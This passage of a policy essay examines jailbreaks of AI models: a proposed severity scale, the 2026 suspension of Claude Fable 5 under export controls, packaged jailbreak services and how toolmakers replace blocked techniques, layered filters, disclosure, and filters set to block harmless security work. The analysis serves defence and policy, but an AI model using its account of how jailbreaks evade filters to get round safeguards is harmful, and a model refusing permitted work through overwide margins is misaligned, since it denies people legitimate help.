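The earlier formulas for how many people a tool adds also multiply their factors. But Anthropic describes only the levels as roughly logarithmic, so this is an interpretation.

The calculated level is a minimum, so nobody can lower it. A developer can raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no fix is likely soon. The ban on lowering it stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing total, but a developer can still score the individual axes too low.

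If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial, and the other three axes would have counted too. The same finding today would get the jailbreak CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

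That second jailbreak would still be CJS-0 even if somebody sold it as an app with a single button. The same app could have mattered a great deal in the 2021 case. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets full marks if it is public.

Paid services are hard to score on this axis. Their customers never see the technique, so someone applying the axis literally might give a low score to a jailbreak that thousands of subscribers use every day. It would make more sense to count access to the tool as access to the technique.

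The scale's baseline also moves, because Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever attackers can already use, including weaker AI models. When somebody releases a more capable uncensored model, jailbreaks of hosted models score lower even though nobody is safer. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but falling scores wouldn't show that misuse was getting harder.

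In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, so the Forum seems to have kept its general approach. A scale that competitors share is also more useful to governments, because otherwise one company could rate a technique "minor" and another could rate it "critical".

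A developer still can't tell from a jailbreak's severity how many people will use it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems from software security, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps organisations decide how soon to act. A system like EPSS could help with jailbreaks, since attackers probably ignore most of them, as they do most software flaws. Developers could start by counting how many accounts try each known technique.

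### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The CJS scale came out of a dispute over a single jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report described earlier, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The controls covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script to record when access ended, lost it at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time that day.

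The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks offline. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

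Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to CNAS, the administration stressed that the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak that was narrow and not universal.

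Anthropic then tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could also do this, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the CJS scale, the capability gain would be zero or close to it.

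This is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique isn't. A method that gets a model to discuss easy flaws might also work on difficult ones, and comparing answers about the easy ones can't rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Support from within that department would be a notable concession, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

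Anthropic also had an interest in the scale it later proposed, which would give its own incident a very low rating. The rule behind that rating is still sensible, because shutting down a model does little to hinder attackers when competing models do the same things for anyone who asks.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS considered the severity unresolved. It also mentioned a jailbreak that sounds more worrying than Amazon's. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks carried out by an AI agent. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the Institute's technique worked only on a limited range of requests.

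CNAS would judge jailbreaks by their universality, depth, diffusion, and what they unlock. Depth is the most useful addition to Anthropic's list. It separates a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task, and agents let people with little hacking knowledge complete an attack. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read a public post. A packaged tool can move a technique from one end of that range to the other without changing anything else about it.

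CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for new jailbreak reports. The agencies would reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess the risk, and only then choose a response, ranging from a patch to an end to public access. In June, the testing on other models came after the shutdown. A few days of testing beforehand might or might not have changed the decision, but officials would have known that Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing.

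### Defences against copiers

Most people who use jailbreaks didn't invent them, so blocking known techniques stops many users with little effort. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had a new filter ready that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases.

A packaged tool makes this harder because its customers are copiers but its maker may be an expert. When the developer blocks a jailbreak, the toolmaker can replace it, and the customers may notice only a short interruption. If the developer takes D days to block each version and the toolmaker then takes R days to release a working replacement, the tool works for this share of the time:

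D ÷ (D + R)

The numbers below are invented.

| Developer blocks a version after | Toolmaker replaces it after | Share of the time the tool works |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 91% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 25% |
| 1 day | 30 days | 3% |

Developers can reduce D by looking for jailbreak tools. A service that forwards requests to a hosted model sends its jailbreak through the developer's systems every time a customer uses it. The developer can buy a subscription, send a recognisable request and see what arrives. One fix then breaks the tool for every customer at once, which is easier than dealing with thousands of people who each paste a slightly different prompt.

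R depends on what the developer blocks. If the filter recognises only a jailbreak's wording, a toolmaker can reword it, as Timm and colleagues did with public prompts. If the filter recognises the underlying idea, the toolmaker needs a new one, which takes longer. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

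Account bans mainly hurt copiers who have one personal account, since sellers can replace theirs. But bans also hinder experts who use software to search for new jailbreaks. The adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out of its tests query the live model repeatedly, which gives the developer a long record of suspicious requests. Bans work better with identity checks, which help the developer tell when a new account belongs to someone it has already banned.

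### Defences against experts

An expert can work around any single filter, given time. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend screening the model's input, written reasoning and output, using both the text and signals from inside the model. Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1³). If the same disguises work against all three, as they would against three copies of one filter, the figure stays near 10%.

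Layered filters have made experts work much harder. CNAS reports that in January 2026 testers found no universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's defences in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, although they did find narrower ones. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute announced its automated technique.

In April 2026, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, but FAR.AI's toolkit found none around the end of June. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but defences that stop most packaged attacks and only delay the best specialists would also produce these results.

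Some experts will defeat the safeguards, and bug bounties pay them to tell the developer how. A bounty won't tempt someone who wants to cause harm, but it may reach someone who would otherwise sell a technique to a toolmaker. Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without well-paid legitimate channels might turn to the black market, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Yet the programme Anthropic opened for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing.

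Restricting access to verified users works even if the public model's safeguards fail, as long as the public model lacks the restricted abilities. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 don't quite meet this condition because they share an underlying model, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle give the public what Anthropic reserves for its partners. Thieves can also take over a verified account, as Microsoft alleges Storm-2139 did with Microsoft customers' access keys.

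Identity checks would also have let Americans keep their access in June, when an order about foreign nationals cut them off too because Anthropic could not verify who its users were. Checks would also let Anthropic open more abilities to professionals. It plans to block all Fable 5 users from developing exploits and testing networks by breaking into them, both normal parts of security work, until it can better limit these abilities to people it trusts.

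### When a weaker model will do

None of these defences helps if the attacker can get a good enough answer elsewhere. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write the harmful requests for their tests. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests because commercial ones often refused. A criminal who gets a refusal can switch models just as easily. In *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested.

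A small calculation shows where extra work on safeguards does the most good. Suppose that four hosted models could all help with a task, and that a persistent attacker has an 80% chance of jailbreaking the first, 50% for the second, and 1% for each of the other two. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 90% chance of getting through somewhere:

1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.90

Making the two strongest models impossible to jailbreak leaves the attacker's overall chance of success at 90%. That chance falls to about 12% if the two weakest models are improved until the attacker has a 5% chance against each. These numbers are invented, and a person who fails on one model is probably more likely to fail on the next, but the general conclusion doesn't depend on these details. When all four models can do a task, the two companies with the best safeguards can barely reduce the attacker's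 overall chance by improving them.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to improve the models with the weakest safeguards. Under Version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks on its list should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list contains the 67 building blocks from FAR.AI's toolkit and rules for combining them, so a developer can generate thousands of test prompts and train its filters on the ones that succeed. FAR.AI chose this level because other companies already reach it with publicly described defences, so a model that fails is worse protected than it needs to be. A model may still have serious weaknesses after passing.

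The level looks realistic, because the previous flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood the toolkit as well as the current ones did.

Fixing the weaknesses that an automated test finds should also hinder experts who use the same building blocks. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations tended to do best on the same pairings of model and subject as the random ones. Across ten pairings, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. An expert using these building blocks therefore mostly exploits weaknesses that a simple search already reveals. This doesn't extend to adaptive attacks, which Version 1.0 leaves for later.

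The standard is voluntary, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, which would put pressure on companies that want public contracts. FAR.AI tests models for many developers, so it has some interest in a standard that calls for testing, though its word isn't the only support for a common minimum.

Open-weight models are the biggest gap, because their users can remove any safeguards the standard requires. A minimum standard for hosted models is therefore most valuable for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do well, and there will be fewer of those tasks as open-weight models improve.

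### Who should learn about a jailbreak?

Open red-teaming tools let a company that buys a chatbot test it before customers use it, and let outside researchers check a developer's claims. But releasing these tools can also give a working attack to people who copy others' methods. Kenna's data on software flaws support telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing it only once a patch exists.

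It is less clear when a jailbreak has been patched than when a software flaw has. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. There may never be a safe date to publish a working prompt for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies stay unpatched.

FAR.AI published its results, its test method and a description of the types of technique, but it withheld some attacks and sent complete transcripts only to the affected companies. This leaves people who only copy attacks with nothing to paste. An experienced toolmaker could still learn something from the descriptions, though probably not much that other experts don't already know. This seems a good rule for research papers. A finished tool is harder to release safely, because testers need the same working attacks that make it risky. Its makers could give the newest attacks only to testers they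 have vetted and put the old, widely blocked ones in the public version.

Private reporting works only if somebody reads the reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but the only response was an automatic reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google offers a thumbs-down button on individual replies, but it doesn't let users describe a technique or show them whether anyone has read the complaint.

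OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people they admit to a bounty programme. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that can bar them from discussing a jailbreak indefinitely, even after it is fixed, and it is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks lets anyone submit one without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and tell other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure over Fable 5 explains the difference, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less serious than hacking ones.

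They also suggest that companies may stay silent for legal reasons, because recording a warning about a model could create evidence for somebody who later sues. This is plausible, but they don't show that it explains any particular company's failure to reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected developers
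- publish the criteria for grading a jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year, for hacking as well as weapons
- routinely share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers

Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish when the embargo ends. Participating companies would pay the bounties. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the center's process.

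Sharing jailbreak warnings between companies would be particularly useful against packaged tools. A service whose jailbreak stops working on Claude can switch to Grok the same day, unless SpaceXAI has received the same warning. Some of this sharing may already happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

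A clearinghouse would be risky because it would hold the most powerful working jailbreaks, which thieves and intelligence services would badly want, and each company added to the distribution list could leak them. Its proposers also have an interest in it, since outside testers would gain money and public credit. But at present, a researcher who finds a dangerous weapons jailbreak must choose between staying silent indefinitely, sending an email that goes unanswered and posting on X. A monitored address for reports costs very little to open, so developers that lack one have no good reason to wait for the clearinghouse.

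### Taking toolmakers to court

Developers can also take action against the people who make the tools. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 led to the seizure of a central website, and police operations against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, reduced attacks for a few weeks at a time. A temporary disruption is worthwhile if it keeps away newcomers who don't know where else to find a tool.

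Lawsuits work best against a commercial service with a website, a payment system and identifiable staff. Microsoft could also point to allegedly stolen access keys. A developer would probably find it harder to sue somebody who only published a prompt or a red-teaming program, particularly since honest testers use the same programs. Defendants may live in countries that won't cooperate, and a court order can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Suing makes sense mainly against sellers who keep coming back, because a case takes months or years, while a filter update can break a tool in a day.

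### What strict filters cost everyone else

Developers could immediately stop more jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks even slightly suspicious. Anthropic did some of this with Fable 5. It sorts hacking requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as developing exploits. It mostly wants to allow low-risk uses, such as scanning public systems, and does not want to block benign uses, such as debugging. But it deliberately set the filter to catch many requests just outside the dangerous groups, and it made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model.

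The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that only slightly fools the filter gets a harmless request through rather than a dangerous one. But it also disrupts legitimate work. Anthropic admits that it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and that the filter it added after Amazon's report interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Even some prohibited activities, such as evading security software, are routine for people who test their own company's defences.

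Because attackers are rare, a small increase in the error rate affects many people. In an invented example, a developer receives a million security-related requests, of which 100 come from attackers.

| Filter | Attackers' requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal margin | 95 | About 10,000 (1%) |
| Wide margin | 99 | About 30,000 (3%) |

The wider margin stops four more of the attackers' requests and about 20,000 more harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless requests may be well justified if each of the four would have helped somebody shut down a power grid, but it makes very little sense if the attacker can get the same answer from another model a minute later.

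Over-blocking may even increase demand for jailbreak tools. A security tester who can't get a legitimate job done has a reason to try a jailbreak or an uncensored model, and both take the tester outside the developer's monitoring. Anthropic reduces the problem by telling Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request and passing the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, so users often get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

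Public tests can encourage or discourage excessive caution. FAR.AI's test counts only successful jailbreaks, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would score very well in that domain. Artificial Analysis also measures whether a model answers harmless requests, so refusing everything is a poor way to rise in its ranking. A government that adopts the Minimal Standard for its purchases should also require a test that includes harmless requests.

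Safety margins should be widest for requests that only the most capable models can answer, because an attacker who is refused has no better alternative. Anthropic already applies this principle to finding software flaws, at least in its stated policy. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to let defenders use it to find the rest.
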